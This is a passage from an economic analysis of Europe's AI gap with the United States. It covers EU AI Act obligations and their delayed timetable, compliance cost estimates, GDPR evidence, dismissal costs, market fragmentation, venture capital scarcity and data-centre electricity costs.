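A customer has less to do than the seller. It must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the system. But Mills (2026) stresses in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* that it can't pass all responsibility to the seller. A city council, unlike an ordinary private employer, would also have to assess the effect on applicants' fundamental rights before using the software. The Commission is taking comments on a template for that assessment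 until 15 January 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

If the firm built its software on an OpenAI model, OpenAI would be responsible for the model and the firm for the ranking system. The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. For this firm, the maximum is €180,000.

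None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Since February 2025, however, the firm has not been allowed to sell a tool that reads applicants' emotions in video interviews. The GDPR also restricts letting a computer alone make decisions that seriously affect people, so a customer that let the software reject applicants automatically could already be breaking the law.

### The timetable after the digital omnibus

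The EU changed the timetable in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. These are the main dates as of December 2026.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited uses |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes; fines for developers of general-purpose models |
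| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material; machine-readable marking by generative systems sold before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each country to have a "sandbox" where firms can test AI under supervision |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses such as recruitment (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

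The EU postponed the high-risk rules mainly because it was not ready to apply them. Firms were supposed to have detailed technical standards, and those that followed them would be presumed to comply with the rules. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the European Parliamentary Research Service says the others are still in development. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), acknowledges that these delays, and slow preparation by national governments, made the burden "heavier than expected".

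Firms learned the final terms only nine days before the old deadline, when the EU published the law on 24 July, as the law firm Garrigues points out. A recruitment-software company that had prepared on time had spent money 16 months early, working from incomplete guidance, and was worse off than a rival that had done nothing. That gives firms a reason to wait again before 2027.

Another clause could slow improvements to existing products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems on sale before 2 December 2027 have to meet the high-risk requirements only if their developers substantially modify them afterwards. (Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) The recruitment firm could therefore launch a version in November 2027 and avoid the cost as long as it made only minor changes. Its customers would then get an older product, and job applicants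 would have less protection.

Some changes do reduce the burden. Companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets now get several concessions that previously applied only to smaller companies, including simpler documentation and lower caps on fines. Employers now have to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it. Machinery makers have fewer duties under the AI Act because the sector has its own safety law. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". That is fair for the recruitment firm, whose main duties have only been delayed, but too harsh for machinery makers.

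The delay to the AI Act also benefits firms that use AI. Banks, which use it to assess borrowers, welcomed the delay (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

### Missing authorities and legal uncertainty

Each EU country was supposed to name two kinds of authority by August 2025: one to police AI systems on the market and one to approve the bodies that inspect them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the law, counted nine countries that had named both by 17 June 2026. Another 12 had named one or had proposals pending, including Germany, France and Poland. Six had named neither: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece.

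Even this count is open to dispute. The institute lists Denmark among the nine, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that Denmark had not yet named a national supervisor. The law firm CMS, by contrast, found about 2,000 notified authorities, since countries can list their existing regulators for finance, policing and so on (*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*). A firm selling in several countries may have trouble finding the right authority, and different authorities may interpret the law differently. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) also warns of uneven enforcement. In the short run, though, a firm is unlikely to be fined in a country that has no authority.

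Surveys suggest that legal uncertainty matters more than the price of AI. In *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, Markeviciute presents Eurostat's 2025 results for firms with at least 50 employees.

| Reason for not using AI, % of firms | 50–249 employees | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 10.5 | 10.3 |
| Data protection and privacy | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| Unclear legal consequences | 7.5 | 8.1 |
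| Cost | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| AI is not useful | 2.1 | 1.6 |

These percentages look small because they are shares of all firms. Among firms that considered AI but don't use it, about 70% named a lack of expertise. If the ratio of legal uncertainty to lack of expertise is the same in that group as among medium-sized firms, about half of the group named unclear legal consequences (7.5/10.5 × 70% = 50%). Firms could give several reasons, so this does not mean that clearer law would have persuaded half of them to adopt AI. But it does make legal uncertainty a more serious obstacle than one would expect, given that most users have only modest duties.

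### The cost of the AI Act

The best-known estimate of the AI Act's cost is €31 billion over five years. It comes from *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), a report on the Commission's draft by Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology. Mueller also predicted that the Act would reduce AI investment by almost 20%.

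Mueller drew on a study for the Commission by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) and two consultancies. They assumed that an average AI system cost €170,000 and that meeting the requirements would cost €29,277 a year, or about 17% of the system's cost. He applied that 17% to forecasts of AI spending, so his €31 billion figure implies total spending of about €182 billion.

Three researchers from CEPS, Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that he had misused their work. The requirements apply only to high-risk systems, which they expected to make up about 10% of the total. The 17% also applies only to a company that does none of the required work already, and most serious developers test and document their products anyway. The first correction alone gives

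€31 billion × 0.10 = €3.1 billion

or about €0.6 billion a year. That is less than 0.01% of EU GDP, and even Mueller's full figure would be only about 0.03% a year.

The CEPS researchers were right about the main error, but their 10% estimate for the share of AI systems that are high-risk may be too low. In 2023 the German initiative appliedAI assessed 106 AI systems used in business against the draft law. It judged 18% high-risk and 42% not high-risk, and could not decide about the other 40%. Mueller's total becomes €5.6 billion if 18% of systems are high-risk, and €18 billion if all the unclear cases are as well. These are rough limits, because the sample was not representative and the final law is narrower in places.

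Nobody can yet measure what the high-risk duties cost, because they have not begun. Recent press reports still rely on estimates. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026) gives about €29,300 per system a year, which is almost certainly the 2021 figure rounded. Mills cites a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems.

For a small developer, quality management could cost more than the individual product. The CEPS study put the cost of setting up such a system from nothing at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. (The top of this range plus a year's maintenance gives the €400,000 that Mueller warned a small business might pay.) If the recruitment firm spreads the initial cost over five years, its yearly bill at the lower end is

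€193,000 / 5 + €71,400 + €29,300 = €139,300

or 2.3% of its sales. At the upper end it is 2.8%. If the firm normally earns a 10% profit margin, it loses about a quarter of its profit. A competitor with sales of €600 million and the same costs would barely notice them. The true figure should be lower for a firm that already has procedures its corporate customers insist on, and the Act allows small firms simpler ones. Still, the burden on small developers of high-risk systems could be heavy even though the cost to the whole economy is tiny.

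### What happened under the GDPR

The GDPR has applied for long enough to have measurable effects. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare EU firms with similar American firms before and after the law took effect. EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than they would have if they had followed the American trend. The researchers calculate that a 20% rise in the cost of data would have had the same effect.

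The effect on a firm's total costs depends on how much it spends on data. If data account for 2% of total costs, a 20% rise in the cost of data adds 0.4% to the total. For a software company with a share of 10%, it adds 2%. The comparison with American firms makes the study fairly convincing, but the records come from one provider and would miss data that firms moved elsewhere. Some of the deleted data may also have been of little use. The GDPR requires firms to keep only the personal data they need, so part of the 26% reduction in stored data is an intended effect of the law.

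Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found a larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that the GDPR caused about a third of the apps to disappear, and the number of new ones fell by half. Most of the apps that left had few users. The loss of new apps matters more because developers can't tell in advance which will succeed. If one in 1,000 becomes popular, a fall in launches from 100,000 to 50,000 means 50 fewer popular apps. Using a model of this process, the researchers estimate that the GDPR reduces both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

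This result is less certain than the one for cloud computing. The Play Store is a worldwide market and many developers around the world have European users, so researchers have no good group of unaffected apps for comparison. Other changes around May 2018, including changes to Google's own rules for its store, could account for some of the fall. The long-run figure also depends on the model.

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) studied investors in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*. They compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after the law took effect. The number of EU deals fell by 17.6% relative to the American trend, and the amount raised in an average deal fell by 39.6%. Together these imply that investment halved:

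(1 − 0.176) × (1 − 0.396) = 0.50

But the data end a few months after the law took effect, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would apply it. European venture investment reached a record in 2021, which makes a lasting fall of half hard to believe. American investment also reached a record that year, so the European record doesn't show that the relative loss disappeared.

These studies measure what firms lost, but neither they nor GDP count the value people gained from having more control over their data. That gain is real, because some people use the control. *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) found that the GDPR reduced the number of consumers an online travel intermediary could observe by 12.5%. The remaining consumers were easier to track over time and worth more to advertisers, which offset part of the loss.

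The GDPR also seems to have helped the largest American companies relative to smaller suppliers. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors shortly after the law took effect, and that the vendor market became 17% more concentrated. Google benefited most. A website that wants to limit its legal risk keeps the best-known supplier and drops the others.

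All this evidence predates generative AI. The GDPR could matter more now because developers train models on huge amounts of text that includes personal data, and a firm that collected data for one purpose may not be free to use it for another. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to state explicitly that developers can rely on their "legitimate interest" to train AI on personal data without asking each person for consent.

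However, the GDPR covers data about machines only if the data relate to a person. A turbine maker can train AI on vibration readings without anyone's consent, so the law does little harm to the industrial uses where Europe's data are most likely to be an advantage. Since September 2025, another law, the Data Act, has given owners of connected machines a right to the data those machines produce. This helps firms that want to pool such data but somewhat disadvantages manufacturers that would have kept the data to themselves.

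### Products withheld or delayed

Several well-known AI products reached the EU late.

| Product | First US release | EU release | Delay | Law involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months | GDPR |
| Meta's assistant Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Digital Markets Act |

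None of these delays came from the AI Act. Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises many American technology companies for the whole EU, questioned Google about Bard and asked Meta to pause its plans to train AI on Europeans' posts. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to open their systems to competitors. Language support was probably also a factor for Apple, because the first version of its AI features worked only in English, and French, German, Italian and Spanish were added in the same update that brought the features to European iPhones.

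These are also mainly consumer products, and European firms had alternatives throughout. Assume that AI adds 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, as in Bergeaud's estimate, and that half of this gain reaches Europe six months late. European output is then lower than it would have been by

0.3% × 0.5 × 0.5 years = 0.075%

The loss does not grow if the delay stays the same. An 18-month delay for every important product would cause a much larger loss, 0.45%, but most products have not been that late.

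When AI companies withhold models from the EU, this can hurt developers more than users. In 2024 Meta released versions of its Llama models that could interpret images and let others download and build on them, but it excluded companies based in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. The exclusion did not cover users of finished products, so a Boston start-up could sell customers in Berlin an app built on the models, but a Berlin start-up could not build one. The damage was probably limited because French and Chinese models offered substitutes, but European developers still lost an input that their American rivals had.

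### The IMF's estimate

The main estimate comes from the IMF's 2025 study, which finds that regulation could cut Europe's gains from AI by more than 30%. The study projects that AI will raise TFP by about 1% over five years, so the loss would be about 0.3% in total, or 0.06 percentage points a year.

The researchers did not measure how much rules reduce AI use. They identified tasks, occupations and industries that rules affect, and then assumed that exposure to AI there would be 50% lower. If a share s of the gains comes from affected work, the loss is

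loss = 0.5 × s

A loss of 30% therefore means that about 60% of the gains come from work that some rule affects. If the rules reduced exposure in that work by 10% instead of 50%, the total loss would be only 6%. The result shows how widely regulation affects the work that AI can do, but not how strongly it restricts AI, which is the point in dispute.

The study also covers rules well beyond the AI Act and the GDPR, including national requirements for particular occupations, such as laws that reserve certain legal or medical work for licensed professionals. The United States has many such rules too, so only part of the loss would widen its productivity gap with the EU. Even if all of it did, 0.06 points a year is less than a tenth of the 0.7 points by which American productivity growth has exceeded the EU's since 1995.

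However, the loss is a percentage of the gain, so it grows as AI becomes more useful. If AI raised TFP by 7% over ten years, as Aghion and Bunel estimate, losing 30% of that would reduce the gain by 2.1 percentage points, or about 0.2 points a year. The same rule could reduce productivity much more when AI can do most of the work in a regulated profession than when it only drafts emails.

### The case that other causes matter more

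Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that Europe's weakness in technology has causes other than digital regulation. She points to problems that repealing the GDPR and the AI Act would not fix: divided national markets, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, a culture that punishes failure, and a poor record of attracting skilled migrants.

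The timing supports Bradford's argument. American companies took the lead in search, online retail and social media long before the GDPR took effect in 2018, and most of the productivity gap that Draghi attributes to technology also came earlier, so the GDPR can't be the main cause of either. But Europe already had stricter privacy rules than the United States. *Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising* (Goldfarb and Tucker, 2011) found that an EU directive from 2002 reduced the effectiveness of banner advertisements by about 65%, judged by whether people who saw them said they intended to buy. Many young internet companies depended on advertising. Bradford's argument about the main causes is persuasive, but regulation may still have slowed European firms.

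Supporters also claim that the rules increase demand for AI. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, argues that regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. This is plausible, because a personnel manager can't inspect the code of recruitment software, and a CE mark could give her a reason to trust a small supplier she has never heard of. Some firms in the ECB's survey gave distrust of AI's results as a reason for not using it more.

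Yet there is no good evidence of this benefit so far. The high-risk rules do not yet apply, and surveys still find low trust in AI on both sides of the Atlantic, eight years after Europe adopted stricter privacy rules. Trust also depends on clear rules, and many firms say the legal consequences are unclear.

American companies also face the same rules when they sell in Europe. The rules cover non-EU developers even if only the output of their systems is used in the EU, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The Commission has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. Some American rules are similar. Since 2023, New York City has required a yearly bias audit of software that helps employers choose whom to hire.

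The EU's AI rules treat European and American firms more equally as developers of AI than as users of it. A European developer of recruitment software and its American competitor need the same documentation to sell in Europe. But the American firm can grow at home first and pay for European compliance later from a larger income, while the European one needs the documentation to serve its first customers. Among users, a company in Bavaria that uses AI to hire people there has to follow the AI Act, while a company in Ohio that uses it to hire people in Ohio doesn't. This difference is important because the use of AI matters most for productivity.

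Danish firms are about eight times as likely as Romanian ones to use AI, according to Eurostat, although the same GDPR and AI Act apply in both countries. EU law evidently does not prevent high adoption. Ferrando and colleagues found that concerns about data, privacy and ethics made up 18% of firms' answers in the countries with the highest AI use, 21% in the middle group, and 16% in Italy and Ireland, which had the lowest use. If these concerns held back the lagging countries, their share should be highest in Italy and Ireland.

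Comparisons between member states can't detect an effect that is the same in all of them. If the GDPR lowered adoption by five percentage points in every member state, Denmark would still be far ahead of Romania. Comparing Britain with the United States helps somewhat, because the AI Act doesn't apply to firms that operate only in the British market. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, British workers spent only about half as much of their time using generative AI as Americans did. The AI Act can't explain that gap, but the GDPR might explain part of it, since Britain kept its own version of the law after leaving the EU.

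## Employment law, divided markets and scarce risk capital

The GDPR and the AI Act came too late to explain America's early lead in digital technology. Three other common explanations are that European companies pay too much to close failed projects, that national borders still divide their home market, and that too few investors will take large risks.

### The cost of failure

Most attempts to build a new kind of product fail, and the company then has to dismiss or redeploy the people who worked on it. Oliver Coste, a technology entrepreneur, and Yann Coatanlem, of the think tank Club Praxis, argue that dismissals are so expensive in most of Europe that risky projects lose money there even when they would be profitable in the United States. The cost includes severance pay and, according to Coste (2025), the losses a business makes while management negotiates with staff representatives.

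For a group of projects,

profit = value of the successes − investment − number of failures × closing cost

Take ten invented projects, each costing €10 million and employing 60 people who earn €5,000 a month. Two succeed, and each success is worth €70 million. Ignoring closing costs, the company earns €140 million on an investment of €100 million. Now suppose that closing a failed project costs either 7 or 31 months' pay per person, which is €2.1 million or €9.3 million per project:

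Low closing costs: 140 − 100 − (8 × 2.1) = €23.2 million profit

High closing costs: 140 − 100 − (8 × 9.3) = €34.4 million loss

To break even, the company with low costs needs about 17% of its projects to succeed, and the company with high costs needs 24%.

High closing costs do much less harm to safer projects. If eight of the ten projects succeed and each success is worth €15 million, the profit is €15.8 million with low closing costs and €1.4 million with high ones. A European company can therefore still make money by improving an engine, but not by developing a risky new kind of software.

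The calculation assumes that everyone on a failed project loses their job. If the company with high closing costs found other work for half of them, it would make a profit of €2.8 million. AI laboratories also spend much of their money on computing rather than staff. If each project had the same budget but 15 employees instead of 60, high closing costs would be €2.3 million per failure, about the same as the low closing costs in the original example.

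### Measuring dismissal costs

Coatanlem and Coste first estimated, in *Cost of Failure and Competitiveness in Disruptive Innovation* (2024), that restructuring cost about ten times as much in Western Europe as in the United States. For *Cost of Failure, Disruptive Innovation and Targeted Flexicurity* (2025), they collected restructuring plans from listed companies' accounts and divided the cost per dismissed worker by the company's average pay. The chipmaker Infineon, for example, reported €140 million for 500 dismissals in Germany, which is €280,000 each, or about 50 months of its average salary.

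| Country | Cost per dismissed worker, months of pay | Plans used |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 63 | 12 |
| Italy | 52 | 16 |
| France | 38 | 15 |
| Germany | 31 | 18 |
| Netherlands | 31 | 17 |
| United Kingdom | 18 | 13 |
| Sweden | 10 | 16 |
| United States | 7 | 22 |
| Denmark | 3.3 | 10 |
| Switzerland | 2.5 | A handful |

The German figure is now about four times the American one, not ten, and part of the remaining gap may come from the method. For American companies, Coatanlem and Coste expressed the cost in months of total compensation, including shares, which lowers the number of months. Dropbox's dismissals cost about $89,000 each, but this counts as three months because they put the company's average compensation at $420,000.

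The samples also contain many old telecoms companies, banks and utilities with long-serving staff. In Spain, Vodafone paid 157 months per worker, while the young energy company Holaluz paid 2. Start-ups therefore face a much smaller problem than the averages suggest. Coatanlem and Coste reply that companies with more than 1,000 employees carry out over 80% of American technology research, so it matters more whether large companies can afford to take risks.

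### Denmark and the countries that do not fit

Denmark combines easy dismissal with generous unemployment benefits and retraining, a system known as flexicurity. It protects workers' incomes without making their former employer pay most of the cost. Coatanlem and Coste report that private research spending rose sharply after Denmark's reforms. They propose that other countries loosen dismissal rules, but only for high earners.

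The Danish case is weaker evidence than it looks. Danish employers have had wide freedom to dismiss staff since an agreement with the unions in 1899. The main reforms of the 1990s changed benefits and retraining, so a fall in dismissal costs probably did not cause the rise in research. The drugmaker Novo Nordisk also accounts for much of Denmark's private research. The figure of 3.3 months is also uncertain, because it includes several companies, among them Novo Nordisk, that reported no restructuring costs.

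Dismissing workers is cheap in Denmark, but the country still lacks large software companies. Zendesk and Unity both began in Copenhagen and moved to the United States. Other countries do better than their dismissal costs would predict. The Netherlands has the same average dismissal cost as Germany and is home to ASML, while France, at 38 months, produced Mistral, the EU's best-known developer of language models.

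Coatanlem and Coste compare about ten countries and find a strong negative correlation between restructuring costs and business spending on research in technology and biotechnology, which ranges from 0.1% of GDP in Italy to 3% in Switzerland. But Switzerland also has richer universities and two of the world's largest drugmakers, and with so few countries, the effects of these advantages cannot be separated from those of employment law. Coatanlem and Coste also simulated profits using 20 years of revenue data from 4,200 firms, and found that high restructuring costs reduce profits much more in volatile industries than in mature ones. The simulation confirms the arithmetic behind their argument, but does not show that companies turn down projects because of these costs.

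Draghi accepts the argument in his report, but he relies on Coatanlem and Coste's own recommendation, so the report is not independent support. The cost of failure could plausibly deter large, established companies from starting risky new businesses, but the evidence does not yet show that it is a main cause of Europe's weakness in technology.

### Tariffs that nobody charges

The IMF estimates that in 2020, trade costs between European countries were equivalent to a 44% tariff in the average manufacturing industry, compared with 15% between US states. For services, the figure was as high as 110%, according to an IMF passage quoted by the blog Conversable Economist (2025).

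EU countries charge each other no tariffs, so economists infer these figures from how much the countries trade. They use a gravity model, which predicts trade between two places from the size of their economies, the distance between them and factors such as a shared language. They then compare how much a country buys from its own firms with how much it buys from firms in another EU country, after allowing for those factors. If B is the ratio between the two, and trade falls by ε% when prices rise by 1%, then

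tariff equivalent = B^(1/ε) − 1

Suppose Germans buy 6.2 times as much from German firms as from otherwise comparable French ones. If ε is 5, the tariff equivalent is 6.2^(1/5) − 1, or 44%. If ε is 8, it falls to 26%.

The method counts anything that makes people buy from their own country as a trade cost. In *Europe's Internal Tariffs* (2025), Lorenzo Bini Smaghi, a former member of the ECB's Executive Board, gives the example of wine. Italians drink mostly Italian wine and the French mostly French, and the model treats this as a barrier. He also objects that the IMF published too little about its data and methods, and that it averaged old EU members with newer ones whose firms have had less time to build up trade.

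Other estimates vary widely. Head and Mayer (2021), in *The United States of Europe*, found that barriers to trade in goods among the 15 older EU members had fallen to about the level of those between US states. Economists at the ECB and national central banks list estimates for goods from 8% to 60% in *What is the untapped potential of the EU Single Market?* (Bernasconi, Cordemans and colleagues, 2025). Their own figures are higher, at 67% for goods and 95% for services, but they call these upper bounds because they include the effect of national tastes, which governments cannot remove.

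Studies of individual products avoid some of these problems. Hoste (2025) modelled the bottled-water industry and found barriers equivalent to a 20% tariff. *Uncovering the Sources of Geographic Market Segmentation* (2025) allows for differences in taste and still finds much larger gaps in prices and product choice between European countries than within them. The gaps between US states are only slightly larger than those within them. Differences in taste therefore cannot explain all of Europe's division, though the 44% figure probably overstates what better policy could remove.

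Bernasconi and colleagues offer a more realistic measure. If every EU country traded as easily with the others as the Netherlands does, trade costs would fall by about 8 percentage points for goods and 9 for services. In their model, this would raise welfare by 1.3% through goods trade and 1.8% through services trade. The combined gain is close to the 2.9% that Bergeaud expects AI to add to euro area productivity over ten years, although welfare and productivity are different measures. The Dutch benchmark could be too ambitious for countries without a port like Rotterdam. It could also be too modest, because Dutch firms face trade barriers too.

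The kind of barrier matters more to a young AI company than the average size of barriers. *Uncovering the Sources of Geographic Market Segmentation* attributes the division of Europe's market mainly to fixed costs, which a company pays however little it sells. Suppose entering each country costs €200,000 in legal, tax and payroll work. Entering 20 countries would then cost €4 million, which is trivial for Microsoft but a fifth of yearly sales for a start-up that sells €20 million of software. As with the AI Act, an American start-up can put off these costs until it has grown large at home.

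### The proposed EU company

The European Commission wants to reduce some of these fixed costs with EU Inc, an optional type of company that would exist alongside the 27 national systems of company law. It proposed the law in March 2026. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, adopted its negotiating position on 23 October, as it announced in *EU Inc* (2026).

The Council kept online registration within two days for at most €100, according to EconoTimes' *EU Council Negotiating Position Omits Proposed Central Register for EU Inc* (2026). It also kept a scheme for paying employees in stock options, which start-ups use to attract people they cannot yet afford, but limited the tax provisions to companies with fewer than 750 employees and no more than €150 million in turnover. It dropped the central register and the chapter on insolvency. Founders fear that without a common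 register they will still have to deal with 27 national systems. Trade unions object that companies could choose where to register to avoid rules on employee representation.

In late October the European Parliament had not yet adopted the position it needs before negotiating with the Council. Euronews' *EU Inc* (2026) reported that obstacles made adoption by the end of the year difficult.

Even the full proposal would leave many barriers in place, including 27 sets of value added tax rules. It would also do little about the cost of failure. In January 2025 the Commission said the new regime would reduce that cost and cover relevant parts of insolvency, labour and tax law. According to INSOL Europe, an association of insolvency specialists, the Parliament asked for national labour and insolvency law to keep applying, and the Council later removed the insolvency chapter.

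### Why banks rarely fund AI start-ups

If a bank lends €1 million to each of ten start-ups and eight fail with nothing to repossess, it needs €5 million from each of the two survivors to get its money back. No ordinary loan pays that much. A venture capital fund buys shares instead, so one company that grows a hundredfold in value can cover the losses from many failures.

This matters more in Europe because its companies depend more on banks. In his March 2026 speech, Lane says young AI companies rely heavily on venture capital because they have high initial costs, uncertain profits and mostly intangible assets. Venture capital in the euro area is growing, and a rising share goes to AI, but the supply remains far smaller than in the United States. Private credit, in which funds lend directly to companies, suits technology better than bank lending. Over the past three years, more than half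 of it has gone to information technology, media and healthcare, compared with about 5% of bank loans. But private credit is also very small in the euro area.

Europe has enough savings. Lane shows that euro area households, companies and financial institutions have all bought more shares in American technology companies. Europe lacks channels that turn savings into risky investments at home, or companies that promise a high enough return. Coatanlem and Coste favour the second explanation. They think European venture funds earn less because the cost of failure makes large European companies worse customers and acquirers for start-ups. If they are right, more public money for venture capital would not solve the problem.

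Foreign investors fill part of the gap. According to Revoltella and colleagues, American investors supplied 42% of the venture capital that AI and data companies in the EU raised between 2014 and 2024. A promising European start-up can therefore often find money, but its investors may want it to move closer to them.

### Start-ups that move abroad

Close to 30% of the "unicorns" founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 (start-ups that reached a value of more than $1 billion) moved abroad, the vast majority to the United States. Lane cites EIB research in which those that left said they did so for better access to capital, a large unified market and simpler regulation. He does not mention high dismissal costs as a reason, though "simpler regulation" could include them.

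Relocation is a serious loss, but it explains only part of Europe's gap with the United States. If 30 of every 100 European unicorns leave, keeping them all would increase the number in Europe by 43%, from 70 to 100. The United States has several times as many as Europe. A company that moves its headquarters may also keep many of its engineers in Europe, though its future jobs and profits, and its founders' next companies, are more likely to be American.

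### Private AI investment

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom, which attracted more than any EU country. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, so US investment was about three times as high relative to GDP.

A few companies account for much of the difference. In 2025 OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion, nearly nine times Britain's total for the previous year. Mistral raised €1.7 billion that year, including €1.3 billion from ASML. The EU is closer in the number of companies. It has more than 7,000 of the roughly 38,000 privately owned AI companies that Revoltella and colleagues counted worldwide, or about 18%. Europeans evidently start plenty of AI companies, but few of these companies have the money to develop frontier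 models, the most capable at a given time. A company that adapts existing models for hospitals or factories needs far less money.

### The middle technology trap

Private research spending in Europe also goes largely to mature industries. Fuest, Gros and colleagues call this the middle technology trap in *EU Innovation Policy* (2024). In 2003 the three American companies that spent the most on research were Ford, Pfizer and General Motors. By 2022 they were Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. The top three in the EU were Mercedes-Benz, Siemens and Volkswagen in 2003, and Volkswagen, Mercedes-Benz and Bosch in 2022.

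It is a trap because every company's choice is sensible. Volkswagen's engineers, suppliers and customers know cars, so the company earns most by spending any extra research money on cars. But improvements to a mature product become harder to find, and Chinese carmakers are catching up.

Ford and General Motors did not become software companies either. Newer American companies outgrew them, so the trap has more to do with how few young European companies become large than with what Volkswagen chooses to research. Small markets and scarce capital explain this shortage better than dismissal costs do. The cost of failure could help explain why Europe's established companies did not build large software businesses.

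Coatanlem and Coste report that the EU's share of worldwide business research in technology fell from 22% to 9% over about 20 years. European companies may still have increased their spending. If the world total quadrupled over that time, for example, EU spending would have risen by more than 60% despite the smaller share.

### AI makers and AI users

Scarce capital is the most direct obstacle for companies that want to build frontier models, because they must spend billions before they know whether customers will pay. Market size matters more for companies that build products on existing models, since they need less money but must sell in many countries to grow. Market size also affects the supply of capital, because investors pay more for a company that can expand quickly. Dismissal costs probably matter least for both kinds of company, as young companies have few long-serving employees.

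For firms that use AI, employment law mainly delays the benefit. If dismissing a worker costs 31 months' pay, a firm that replaces that worker with AI takes 31 months to recover the cost from saved pay, compared with 7 months at the average American dismissal cost. But firms can avoid much of this cost by not hiring replacements for people who leave, and strict rules do not prevent high adoption. The Netherlands has the same dismissal costs as Germany and is among Europe's leaders in AI use.

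Most users don't need venture capital because they can pay for AI subscriptions out of their income. Training and reorganisation are harder to finance. Lane reports that firms that invest in AI worry more about access to finance than firms that don't, especially in industries that make little or moderate use of AI.

Divided markets may do users more harm, because they keep firms small. An AI project that costs €500,000 and cuts yearly costs by 1% pays for itself in one year at a firm with yearly costs of €50 million, but in ten years at a firm with €5 million. National rules can keep firms small even without border barriers. Bini Smaghi criticises the 44% figure but agrees with the IMF that such domestic restrictions on companies' growth are a real obstacle.

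## Computing power, energy and dependence on foreign AI suppliers

Europe has little computing power for training and running AI models relative to the size of its economy. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China had 15%, which left 10% for all other countries. A Federal Reserve note later that year put the EU's share at about 5%. These estimates are rough because the data covered only 10–20% of the world total.

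Europe's share of new capacity seems to be higher. Keynes cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the EU accounts for about 10% of the data-centre capacity added worldwide in 2026. That figure includes data centres that store emails and films as well as those built for AI, so it doesn't prove that Europe is catching up in AI compute. It is also well below the EU's share of world output, about a sixth.

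There is a similar gap in digital investment. Lane reports that, by the ECB's proxy, it made up 13.0% of all investment in the euro area in 2025 and 27.3% in the United States. The gap widened from 2024, when the shares were 12.4% and 24.3%, mainly because Americans built more data centres. The euro area figure includes research by technology companies and the American one doesn't, a difference that makes the gap look smaller.

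Spending is an imperfect guide to strength in AI. According to Revoltella and colleagues, companies invested more than €350 billion in software in the United States in 2024, €110 billion in the EU and €60 billion in China. Yet China has several developers close to the frontier and the EU has none.

### Electricity prices and grid connections

Draghi's report found that European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. This gap matters less for an AI data centre than for a chemical plant, because the data centre spends much more on chips than on electricity.

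Take a data centre that draws 100 megawatts around the clock. Its computing equipment costs €3 billion and lasts five years, and its building and electrical systems cost €1 billion and last twenty. Leaving out interest and staff, that is €650 million a year. The site uses 876,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a year, so its total yearly cost is

At €50 per megawatt-hour: 650 + 44 = €694 million

At €100 per megawatt-hour: 650 + 88 = €738 million

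Doubling the electricity price raises the total cost by about 6%, and tripling it by 13%. In 2024, wholesale electricity cost about €46 per megawatt-hour in Finland, €79 in Germany and €108 in Italy, so a company can avoid much of the extra cost by building in northern Europe.

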